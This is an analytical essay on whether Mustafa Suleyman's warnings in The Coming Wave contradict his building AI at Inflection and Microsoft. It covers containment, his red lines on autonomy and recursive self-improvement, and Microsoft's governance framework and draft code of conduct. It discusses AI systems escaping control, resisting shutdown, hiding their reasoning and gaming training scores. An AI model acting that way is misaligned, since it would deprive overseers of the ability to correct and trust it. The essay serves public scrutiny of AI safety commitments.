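# Mustafa Suleyman's warnings about AI and his work at Inflection and Microsoft: the charge of contradiction and his replies

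## What Suleyman warned about and what he has built

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur and the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that trains the company's own AI models. In 2023, while running Inflection, a start-up that built advanced AI, he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about how hard it will be to keep such technology under human control. He now does the same work with far more money, and critics say it contradicts his warnings.

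Suleyman has faced the charge since his book came out in September 2023. That month, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a group that gives advice on careers in tackling global problems. Wiblin passed on a question that listeners kept sending in: if Suleyman wanted to slow things down, wasn't he speeding up the race he feared by having his company build one of the world's largest supercomputers? He said no, and judging his reasons requires some background.

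### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman wrote the book with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. The "wave" of the title is mainly AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. Part of his case is that the makers of any invention soon lose control of it. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts, and was horrified when most people just wanted to play music. Fridge makers damaged the ozone layer without meaning to. Good intentions don't prevent this, so Suleyman wants something stronger, which he calls containment. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) he defines it as a general power to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still being developed or already in use. Monitoring a technology or writing guidelines for it is not enough unless somebody can also shut it down.

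Suleyman argues that AI and synthetic biology should be harder to contain than earlier inventions, for four reasons that Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs set out in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The technologies are general, as electricity was, so they spread through every industry and can't be confined to one. They improve through fast cycles of trial and correction, and get cheaper as they do. They are increasingly autonomous, and Suleyman even describes AI systems running their own research and development. Their effects are also lopsided, in that disruption that once took an army or a large industrial base might now come from one laboratory or laptop.

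These properties make each other worse. A general technology has many users with good reasons to keep it, and falling costs add more every year. Only a few of them need to be malicious for it to be dangerous. The incentives, which Suleyman described to Wiblin as overwhelming, add to the problem: states compete with each other, and researchers want to work in the open. The people best placed to act tend to avoid facing the danger, a habit he calls pessimism aversion. He includes a simple faith in regulation. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer", because the governments that would write the rules already face declining trust and polarised politics.

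The first chapter of Suleyman's book is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and the second to last is "Containment Must Be Possible". The obstacles are no smaller by then, and Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that they take up three quarters of the book. Suleyman moves from the first claim to the second because of the stakes. If nobody contains these technologies, small groups get the means to do catastrophic harm. If states prevent that by concentrating power in their own hands, the result is authoritarian. Penguin, his British publisher, describes the way out as "a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia". The "must" therefore expresses a need without proving that anyone can meet it. Suleyman acknowledges this, writing that "such a contradictory view is the most honest assessment of where we are".

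The last chapter has ten steps toward containment, which widen from the engineers outwards to the public:

1. Technical safety: an "Apollo program" of research on AI safety and biosafety.
2. Audits: checks that safety measures work, including third-party evaluation, meaning tests by people outside the company.
3. Choke points: using the few suppliers of advanced chips, cloud computing and frontier AI to slow development and buy time.
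4. Makers: getting critics to help build the technology, with controls in it from the start.
5. Businesses: companies that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Governments: states that build technology themselves, set standards and license developers.
7. Alliances: international agreements on the model of the nuclear treaties.
8. Culture: developers who admit failures and share what they learn from them.
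9. Movements: public pressure on everyone above.
10. Coherence: making the other nine reinforce one another.

Critics can most easily use the book's call to slow development at choke points against him. He wrote his defence in advance, in the call for makers, where he argues that critics put too much faith in op-eds and theoretical frameworks and that "credible critics must become practitioners". Building AI therefore does not in itself breach the book's programme, and anyone who wants to show a contradiction has to find a more specific conflict.

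### From DeepMind to the superintelligence team

Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and ran its applied work. Google bought it in 2014. He told Wiblin that he also spent a huge amount of his time there trying to give outsiders some oversight of the technology. The founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Later, a nine-member outside board at Google collapsed within a week in a dispute over one member's views, and Google's parent company then backed away from a plan to spin DeepMind out with a safety mission in its charter. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of outside oversight. In 2019 he moved to a policy job at Google.

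In 2022 he left and founded Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. By September 2023 Inflection had about 40 staff, over a billion dollars of investment and a chatbot called Pi, which offered conversation and emotional support. Suleyman expected to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day within 18 months. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time.)

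But he set limits. Inflection was not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental work, or superintelligence, a system that would far outdo people. It was also staying away from two capabilities that he thought should give developers pause. The first was autonomy, by which he meant systems designed to set their own goals and make decisions without human oversight. This goes further than what the industry now calls an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction between steps, though there is no sharp line between the two. The second was recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each version of an AI helps produce a more capable one. These were early versions of his red lines, the capabilities or conditions at which he has said developers should not proceed.

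Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues in March 2024, and put him in charge of its consumer AI, including the Copilot assistant. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited what he could build. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models and, according to Fortune (2026), had invested $13 billion in the company. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract between the two companies barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and from training any model above a certain size.

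The cap limited computing power, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Larger models and more training data require more of it, so the cap limited capability even at a company that could afford any number of chips. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had been barred from independent work on AGI until 2030.

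Another term of the partnership made Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI worse. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, under a clause whose wording *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces back to 2019. Microsoft had also agreed not to build a substitute. It therefore had a business reason to want self-sufficiency, its aim of training its own frontier models and no longer depending on OpenAI's, whatever Suleyman believed about safety.

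A new agreement lifted the bar on 28 October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it could now "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". It also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that come after AGI. A cap on computing power remained only if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. Microsoft described that cap as significantly larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time. The companies revised their deal again in April 2026, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

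Nine days after the October agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Its goal is what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays limited, controllable and in the service of people. In March 2026 he handed Copilot to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, so that he could spend his own time training models. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* reproduces the memos that Suleyman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent to staff. Both memos mention research breakthroughs or world-class models, as well as cutting the cost of running AI. In his, Suleyman wrote, "I came to Microsoft with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence".

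That statement is hard to reconcile with the dates. Six months before he joined Microsoft, he had said that his company was not trying to build a superintelligence, and the contract in force when he arrived prohibited such a project. Perhaps he was giving employees a neater account of the past. Microsoft's lack of an AGI programme between March 2024 and October 2025 is also not evidence of his restraint, since the contract left him no choice.

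### Three claims inside one charge

People who call Suleyman's position contradictory may mean that he breaks his own rules, that he profits from the warnings, or that his attempt to make AI safe by building it speeds up the race he warns about. Critics treat these as one charge, but each needs its own evidence because any of them could be true without the others.

To show that Suleyman's conduct contradicts his words, a critic needs a specific commitment and an act that breaks it. The most promising candidate is recursive self-improvement (RSI), where two of his statements, read together, look like a reversal. In 2023 he told Wiblin that when developers needed to step back from RSI and autonomy, "then I will. And we should." In November 2025, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* quoted him as saying "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should".

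This may fall short of a contradiction. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers everything from a model that helps engineers tune its successor to a loop that runs with no people in it, so a lot depends on how much control Microsoft's staff keep. He may also have changed his mind, which isn't hypocritical if he says so and gives a reason. He has certainly become more worried about the danger, while taking a larger part in building the technology. In 2023 he put a runaway AI about a decade off and called the obsession with superintelligence a distraction. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg (2025) that it was "very uncertain how we would contain and align" a system so much more powerful than people.

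Suleyman's support for moving fast is weaker evidence of a contradiction. He told Axios "We are accelerationists," which seems to conflict with his written claim that buying time is invaluable, but he added in the same answer that progress could not go without constraints. A Microsoft model that one of those constraints had delayed or stopped would be useful evidence that they have an effect.

Whether Suleyman's warnings serve his commercial interest depends largely on who would bear the burden of the rules he asks for. When he argued to Wiblin for limits on open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run), he granted that the argument was awkward "coming from someone like me that has raised lots and lots of money" and called it "a bit of a total conflict of interest". Inflection kept its own models closed, so limits on open ones would have helped it.

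In the same conversation, though, he said it was good that Llama 2, Facebook's open model, was available, and he confined his warning to models several generations later. Someone who only wanted to hold back competitors would have started with Llama 2. Stronger evidence about his motive, either way, would be rules he has backed that cost Microsoft money, or warnings he dropped once they became inconvenient. He has not dropped them altogether. Euronews published *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) in September 2026, ten months after he launched the superintelligence team. Proving his motive would not settle whether the warnings are true.

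Wiblin's listeners claimed that building AI speeds up the race. This is the hardest of the charges to test, because it depends on what everyone else would have done without Suleyman. He answered that a larger training run was not dangerous in itself, that the main threat to states was the spread of power to many hands, and that a model like Inflection's lacked the autonomy to do harm alone. He also thought that rivals would go ahead regardless: "Me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed."

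The first half of that answer is less convincing now that he aims to build superintelligence rather than a chatty assistant. The second half is hard to reconcile with his plan to use choke points, which would work only if the choices of a handful of companies could slow everyone down. His own history is also evidence against it. Semafor wrote that Google's purchase of DeepMind "in many ways kicked off today's AI race". If so, a company he helped to found has already changed the pace once, though he was only one of three founders and Google had its own plans.

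To judge his work at Microsoft, it would help to know whether rivals spent more or released sooner once the company joined in, and whether it leads or follows. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reports Suleyman saying on 7 December 2026 that Microsoft stays two or three months behind the frontier "deliberately", because "the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high". "Cost" here could mean money as easily as risk. And in November 2025 he had told Axios that his team was "a good year or two" from producing frontier models, so Microsoft might well be slightly behind by now without having chosen to be. A follower puts less pressure on the leaders than a company ahead of them would, but a leader that paused for more than two or three months would still have to expect Microsoft to catch up.

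## What critics said of an author who builds what he warns about

Inflection's figures supported the question that listeners sent to 80,000 Hours. On 29 June 2023, about ten weeks before the book came out, Inflection AI (2023) announced a $1.3 billion funding round led by Microsoft, Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia. The round brought its total funding to $1.525 billion, and VentureBeat's *Inflection AI sets off fireworks with $1.3 billion funding* put the company's value at $4 billion. Most of the money would go on a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100s, then the standard chip for training AI. Suleyman said this was about three times the computing power OpenAI had used to train its then-current model, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. Inflection believed it was the largest AI cluster in the world; Meta's had 16,000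 chips.

In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman told Wiblin that 6,000 of the chips were already running, that 1,000 to 2,000 more were arriving each month, and that all 22,000 would be running by December. That pace would have given him about 14,000 at most, not 22,000. He offered the figures as a sign of openness and wanted Google DeepMind to disclose the computing power behind its Gemini model too.

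Suleyman chose to train a model rather than rent one for commercial reasons. Newcomer (2023), in *Cerebral Valley*, reports him saying that a premium product requires control of the underlying model: "We believe in vertical integration."

### What the reviewers objected to

Most reviewers discussed Suleyman's book, *The Coming Wave*, but not his company. The Kirkus Reviews review came closest to accusing him of contradiction. It said he might seem "a strange person to write a book about the dangers of AI", then answered that an expert knows enough to be afraid. Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, likened him to the nuclear engineers who started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they feared the weapons they had made. The comparison is too favorable to him, because the bomb already existed when the engineers raised the alarm, whereas Suleyman was still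 buying chips for his next model.

In *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, a mostly admiring review, the Bentley University mathematician Noah Giansiracusa complains that the book highlights Suleyman's own efforts to raise the alarm and leaves out many people who had been doing so for years. Though his complaint is about credit, it also bears on the advice that critics should build, because readers can't judge that advice without knowing what other critics achieved.

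Suleyman's remedies drew more criticism. Mitcham and Fuchs found something "deeply naive and unrealistic" in many of them, citing the "Apollo program" for AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was daunting, but everyone could tell when engineers had succeeded. Mitcham and Fuchs think AI safety is more like poverty, and doubt that any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous projects worldwide. They also wonder whether Suleyman suffers from the pessimism aversion he warns against. In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force calls most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need.

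A reviewer of *The Coming Wave* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected that researchers don't yet agree on how to give an AI its goals, so one big central programme might discourage the unusual approaches that turn out to matter. The reviewer also noted that the book spends just one sentence on avoiding recursive self-improvement and autonomy, Suleyman's two early red lines. Giansiracusa, however, thought the practical proposals were among the best things in the book.

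This criticism weakens Suleyman's position, though none of it is a charge that he contradicts himself by building AI. An author who only writes can propose a remedy that fails and do little harm. But Suleyman was also building the technology, so if containment can't work, he was adding to a danger that nobody could control.

Worley was the only one of these reviewers who thought Suleyman had exaggerated the danger, and he says the book leaves out the chance that societies will adapt gradually. If he is right, building AI was less reckless than the book implies, but Suleyman was frightening people without good cause. The LessWrong reviewer thought instead that the book's tone was too calm for its own statements about existential risk. Giansiracusa agreed that a lot could go very wrong but objected that Suleyman takes exponential progress for granted, though three years of rapid progress have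 weakened that objection.

### The company's critics and the interview

Forum users were harsher about Inflection than reviewers were about the book. A LessWrong post, *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, cited the company's chips, funding and training plans to argue that it belonged with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, though it seemed to put less effort into safety. When Leong (2023) asked *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, replied that Inflection "doesn't seem to have a safety plan or realize it needs one". He rated it well below Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind on planning for misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

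These were outsiders' impressions of a small company. Stein-Perlman also listed points in Suleyman's favour, for example that he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The criticism is about how careful Inflection was, and Suleyman's defence depends on that.

Wiblin challenged Suleyman directly, first asking how two of his timelines could both be true. Suleyman had said that within two years an AI might run an online business and turn $100,000 into $1 million, but also that developers wouldn't need to slow down for another ten years. He replied that the business would still need some human oversight, and that people misusing a model were a separate problem from a model running out of control by itself. He saw misuse as the immediate worry. For loss of control he stood by "a decade timeframe", meaning a medium term too distant to predict exactly,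 but he still put the chance of some kind of existential threat within that decade at a "nontrivial percentage".

His defence of larger training runs depends on the same distinction. Wiblin restated it as the view that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would just be a much better chatbot, and that it would become dangerous once developers added autonomy and broader goals, perhaps five to twenty years later. Suleyman called this "absolutely right". On this view, developers choose whether to add the dangerous capabilities, and a responsible company can decline to do so.

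But Suleyman also expected models to develop abilities that nobody had designed. When Inflection announced its second model, Inflection-2, Gizmodo's *Inflection AI Is Still Here* quoted him saying that the industry was "just at the very beginning of this scaling curve" and that the capabilities to come were "truly mind blowing". He told Wiblin that alignment, getting a model to behave as intended, was an ability that emerged with each tenfold increase in computing power. His evidence was that larger models had become easier to steer away from racist and toxic output. That is a real improvement, but it shows little about how a system would behave when acting on its own. If useful abilities can emerge from scale, dangerous ones might too, and declining to design them in would be only partial protection.

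Wiblin ended by pointing out that ten years isn't long to solve a hard problem. Suleyman agreed, and said the field needed ten times as many people working on misalignment. He had played the subject down in public as a tactic, because policymakers who heard about superintelligence tended to decide it was not for them.

### The argument that critics should become builders

"Credible critics must become practitioners", the book's reply to people like Wiblin's listeners, is a conclusion without much argument behind it. The LessWrong reviewer complained that it relies on "controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't adequately explain". In the interview he comes closer to explaining them, and his case needs three premises:

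1. People have to build AI to have much influence over it.
2. Others will build it anyway.
3. A careful builder makes the outcome better.

Inflection is a good test because it lasted only two years. When Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* named Sean White as the next chief executive. Fortune (2024) noted that Microsoft mentioned only "several members" of the team joining them. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's competition regulator, found that almost all of the team went. Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

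*Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors* (Mascarenhas and Holmes) called what was left of Inflection "a shell of its former self", though the company told investors they would get their money back. A year later, Tech Brew (2025) interviewed White and noted that he had told others Inflection was no longer focused on building next-generation frontier models.

**Influence requires building.** Inflection did give Suleyman access to government discussions of AI safety. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Britain then asked seven companies for their safety policies before its AI summit that autumn, and *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* lists Inflection among them. Both groups were made up of companies, so an outside critic would not have been included. Suleyman also told Wiblin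 that safety researchers who aren't "at the coalface" will always be a couple of years behind. At DeepMind he had let the philosopher Toby Ord visit nearly every week, and he wasn't sure how much difference it made.

His own career, however, shows that building isn't enough. He co-founded DeepMind and still couldn't get Google to accept outside oversight. Running a company also made him less credible on at least one subject. When he argued for limits on open-source AI, he admitted his conflict of interest and hoped that other people would make the case. Wiblin replied, "Well, I don't run an AI company, and I think you're right," and suggested that the argument might be more credible coming from him.

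Inflection's end supports the argument that others will build AI anyway. The CMA found that Inflection had been unable to materially increase or sustain its number of chatbot users, that it was not an important source of innovation, and that competitors could easily copy its features if consumers came to value them. Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* observed that even 22,000 H100s had not saved the company. If Suleyman had never started it, the larger developers would probably have carried on much as they did.

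This helps him less than it seems to, because if Inflection was too small to speed up its rivals, it was probably also too small to make them more careful. He could answer that it influenced governments without affecting the pace of research, which is possible but a much more modest claim. The premise also covers only one company withdrawing alone, so it doesn't show that several couldn't agree to slow down together.

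Suleyman may have changed his mind about whether one company's timing matters. Wiblin asked him about Anthropic, which Wiblin understood was trying not to be the first to train or release a more powerful model, to avoid intensifying the race. Suleyman didn't believe Anthropic was holding back. He has since said that Microsoft deliberately stays a few months behind the frontier. He gave cost as the reason, but if he also means it as restraint, he now accepts that one company's timing can affect the others.

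**A careful builder makes the outcome better.** Suleyman could point to real restrictions. He told Wiblin that Inflection had deliberately kept Pi from being a general-purpose tool. Pi didn't write code, and the company trained it heavily on human feedback to follow a set behaviour policy. Inflection also offered no API, which would have let other companies build its model into their own software, so outsiders couldn't use the model to mass-produce misinformation.

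Inflection was already relaxing that last restriction by the time of the Microsoft deal. It had started a business for corporate customers, and the CMA understood that it would have supplied them with a model, for example through an API. Mascarenhas and Holmes reported that when Inflection disclosed the departures, it also said it would sell its models through Microsoft's cloud service and later through other cloud platforms. Suleyman had presented the lack of an API as a way of limiting harm, and within months the company was planning to sell access, though this is still far more controlled than the open release he had warned about.

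Inflection also gave other developers little to learn from. It had published the results of its basic training but, as Suleyman told Wiblin, "we haven't published anything on the alignment side". A deeper reason for doubt is that a careful builder can make a safer product but, by Suleyman's own account, can't control what other people later do with the invention. In a passage from his book reprinted in *From the Page* (Rowe, 2025), he writes that the makers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car accident.

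### Why the reply works better against one charge than another

The reply works well against the charge that Suleyman breaks his own rules, because he told critics to build and did so himself. He also said that Inflection was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement, and the forum critics who faulted its safety planning did not show otherwise. The book's call to slow development remains awkward for him, but it is one of ten steps, and he never promised to carry it out alone.

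Suleyman could have sped up the AI race even while following all of his own rules, because competitors may have hurried in response to his work. At Inflection he probably made little difference. The stronger case concerns what happened to its staff. The CMA found that the deal allowed them to continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI inside Microsoft, whose turnover in 2023 was about $212 billion. At Inflection, Suleyman could say that much larger companies would go ahead without him, but he now runs AI development at one of them.

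## Microsoft's models and agents compared with his red lines

Suleyman has stated his limits at least four times since November 2025, in different words each time. Some limits restrict what Microsoft builds and others restrict how a finished model behaves, so a product can comply with one and violate another.

### The limits in his own words

His fullest statement is *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), the essay he published on 6 November 2025 to announce the superintelligence team. In it, he says he wants systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and not "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter. He therefore proposes building narrower systems, which he expects to pose "less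 severe alignment or containment challenges".

As a limit, this is loose. "Tend towards" leaves room for exceptions, and he doesn't say how much autonomy counts as high.

A month later he was firmer, telling Bloomberg's *The Mishal Husain Show* that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. He thought this should be uncontroversial but believed it was rare in the industry. Taken literally, it is his strictest limit, because it covers any system that might get away from its makers, and by the essay's account that includes any superintelligence that improves itself.

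Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it runs to 37 pages and should guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) says the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any breach of the code as a failure. The last rule is meant to keep an AI from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that the models must not hide their reasoning. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, describes a clear chain of command and a set of constraints centred on human control.

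Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not the ones Microsoft hosts for other companies. The code is still a draft, which Microsoft opened to public consultation, and it came out three months after the company's main models of 2026.

Suleyman stated his red line most bluntly to Axios on 30 November 2026. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that developers should then "stop entirely". This seems to rule out his own team's project, since he had written a year earlier that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. He could reasonably reply that alignment may still be possible even if nobody knows how to do it yet, and that research is how developers find out. But he has not said what result would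 convince him that it can't be done.

### Whether any limit has a threshold or a test

One of them does. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's policy for its most capable models, has four published levels of what it calls advanced autonomy:

- **Low:** the model completes a few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour.
- **Medium:** it does a few hours' worth of software work alone, but needs a person's help with complex errors.
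- **High:** it does several days' worth of general work and corrects its own errors, or handles the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert.
- **Critical:** it fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and greatly speeds that research up.

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, staff test it more deeply and rate it. The company can release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and extra protections, and staff then test it again to check that the rating has come down. If Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it promises to "pause development and deployment". Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision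 on release.

So even the critical level, which is close to recursive self-improvement, does not automatically stop anything. It is also unclear how the usual protections would lower the rating. A model that knows how to make a weapon can be trained to refuse questions about it, but Microsoft would presumably want a model that is good at AI research to do AI research. The framework requires the extra protections before deployment, but the company could use such a model internally long before releasing it.

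Microsoft has set no threshold for Suleyman's "run away from us" limit. It added loss of control to the framework only in February 2026, two months after he pledged to observe that limit, and defines it as a model undermining human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. In the same document, the company says it is still researching how to test for this before release and how much risk to accept. It has published a scale for how much work a model can do alone, but not for loss of control, the danger that worries Suleyman most.

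The rules in the code of conduct are easier to test. Evaluators can give a model a task, try to shut it down halfway through and see whether it interferes. A pass would be useful evidence, though only about the situations they tried.

### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026, around its Build conference. The most important was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Suleyman called it general-purpose. Microsoft's website advertises it as having "competitive reasoning and top SWE-Bench Pro results at a mid-weight price". (SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects.)

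"Top" is a marketing claim. Semafor, which interviewed Suleyman just before the conference, wrote that the new models were on a par with the leading ones on industry benchmarks. Suleyman was more modest and said Microsoft was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art "just a few months ago".

By September, Microsoft was advertising five current models on the website where it published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026). They were MAI-Thinking-1, one model each for transcription, images and speech, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which Microsoft calls "agentic" and has built into its coding tools.

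### Four comparisons

| His limit | What Microsoft has done | Is there a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| No high degrees of autonomy | Built a coding agent; expects models to operate people's software for them | Depends on a definition: he hasn't said how much autonomy is high |
| Systems that tend towards specific domains | Trained a general-purpose reasoning model alongside narrower ones | Real, though "tend towards" softens it |
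| Caution about recursive self-improvement | Uses data from its coding tools to improve its models; he says the company is pursuing self-improvement | Real between his statements; not shown in what Microsoft has done |
| No race to AGI | Worked to catch up with the leading companies | Depends on a definition: real if a race means hurrying to match rivals |

When Suleyman warned about autonomy in 2023, he meant AI that sets its own goals and acts without oversight. A coding agent that carries out a programmer's request doesn't do that, but his plans for Microsoft's products go further. He told Semafor that "the model is going to be your control layer", which would check in with the user and then handle the software itself. A person is still involved, but their control depends on how often they must approve the model's actions and whether they understand what they are approving. An agent that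 gets approval once and then works all morning in six programs would fit his description but give its user very little control.

His forecasts are consistent with this. In December 2025 Bloomberg asked whether people would be buying Christmas presents through an autonomous agent within a year, and he was "pretty certain" they would. According to a summary of the podcast episode *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he also predicted that month that an agent would turn $100,000 into $1 million within about two years. He had made the same two-year prediction in 2023, so his expected date had slipped by about two years.

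These were predictions about the whole industry, but in the podcast he also said Microsoft's own business was moving from operating systems and apps to agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* acknowledges that linking models and tools to do more complex tasks "expands the risk landscape".

Lichtenberg reports that Suleyman predicted on 7 December 2026 that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. If he is right and Microsoft stays two or three months behind the frontier, its models should reach the high level of autonomy on the company's own scale at about the same time. Microsoft's framework treats systems at that level as needing extra protection.

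The conflict over specific domains is the clearest of the four, because narrowness was his main reason for thinking that humanist superintelligence would be safer. The essay's example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that Microsoft tested on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It solved 85% of them, against about 20% for the best human doctors. In February 2026 he still described medicine as his team's primary focus, according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a summary of his interview with the Financial Times. Four months later Microsoft's leading release was a general-purpose model.

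In his defence, MAI-DxO coordinates other AI models, and a specialised product may well need a general model underneath. The essay also covers more than narrow systems. The first application it describes is very general, a companion for everyone that helps people learn, act, work and feel supported.

Most of Microsoft's other models are narrow, but nobody feared losing control of a transcription model. The safety argument has to work for the most capable model. If that model is general, Microsoft still has to contain it, however specialised the products built on it are. MAI-Thinking-1 may be safe, but the reason Suleyman gave in the essay doesn't show that it is.

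Suleyman's statements on recursive self-improvement have changed more than what Microsoft has demonstrably done. In 2023 he meant to step back from it when the time came, but by November 2025 he was saying that Microsoft was right to pursue it. In an essay that month he still warned that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity", and Microsoft's framework puts the full automation of AI research at the top of its risk scale. The conditions he attaches to pursuing self-improvement remain vague.

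The method that Semafor calls Suleyman's "hill-climbing machine" is closer to ordinary training than to self-improvement, though it sounds like the latter. Microsoft turns a piece of office work into a simulated environment with a score. The model attempts the task, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Suleyman traces the idea to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Unlike a game of Go, most office work has no clear winner, so much of the difficulty is in designing a score that rewards good work and can't be gamed.

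Microsoft also trains its models on records of how people use its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. It told employees in some divisions to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, partly to save money and improve its own technology. If the engineers who train Microsoft's models also use Copilot, then those models already help to build their successors. That would be a weak form of self-improvement, because people would still choose the tasks and how to score the results. To show that Suleyman had crossed his red line, a critic would need evidence that people no longer had much of a role in the process.

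In the *Moonshots* interview, Suleyman argued that "race" is the wrong word because it implies a zero-sum contest, while the technology spreads everywhere at once. He has a point, since AI companies have risen and fallen without any of them winning for good. But a race can be dangerous without a winner. The usual fear is that each company takes less care because it expects the others to get ahead. He acknowledges that problem in his own essay, where he writes of "immense competitive pressure" and a "collective action problem" in which less safe systems might develop faster.

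Microsoft has been hurrying to build frontier models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes Suleyman saying that the company must train them "at the state-of-the-art level" to be self-sufficient. When Semafor suggested that rivals were too far ahead, he replied that Microsoft had the resources "to make sure that we do catch up". He boasted that it had taken only six months to get that far, although in November 2025 he had told Axios to expect frontier models only after "a good year or two".

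Suleyman has turned down one shortcut at Microsoft, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Avoiding it probably slows the company down, but it also keeps Microsoft's models independent of its rivals' models, so the decision is weak evidence of caution.

### The critics and his answers

Critics who questioned him on these subjects made narrower points. In a June 2026 interview, published by The Verge as *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, Decoder podcast host Nilay Patel challenged Suleyman over a forecast he had made that February. Suleyman had told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks people do "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months, and had named accounting, law, marketing and project management as vulnerable.

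According to AI Directory, he replied that the key word was "tasks", meaning pieces of a job such as writing emails. He had indeed said "tasks", and many jobs do include work that nobody does at a computer. The reply is less reassuring for an accountant, whose job consists largely of computer tasks. It also fits badly with his essay, where he promised AI that "helps support and grow human roles, not take them away". He could still be right that employers will find new work for people, but his forecast about tasks doesn't support that prediction.

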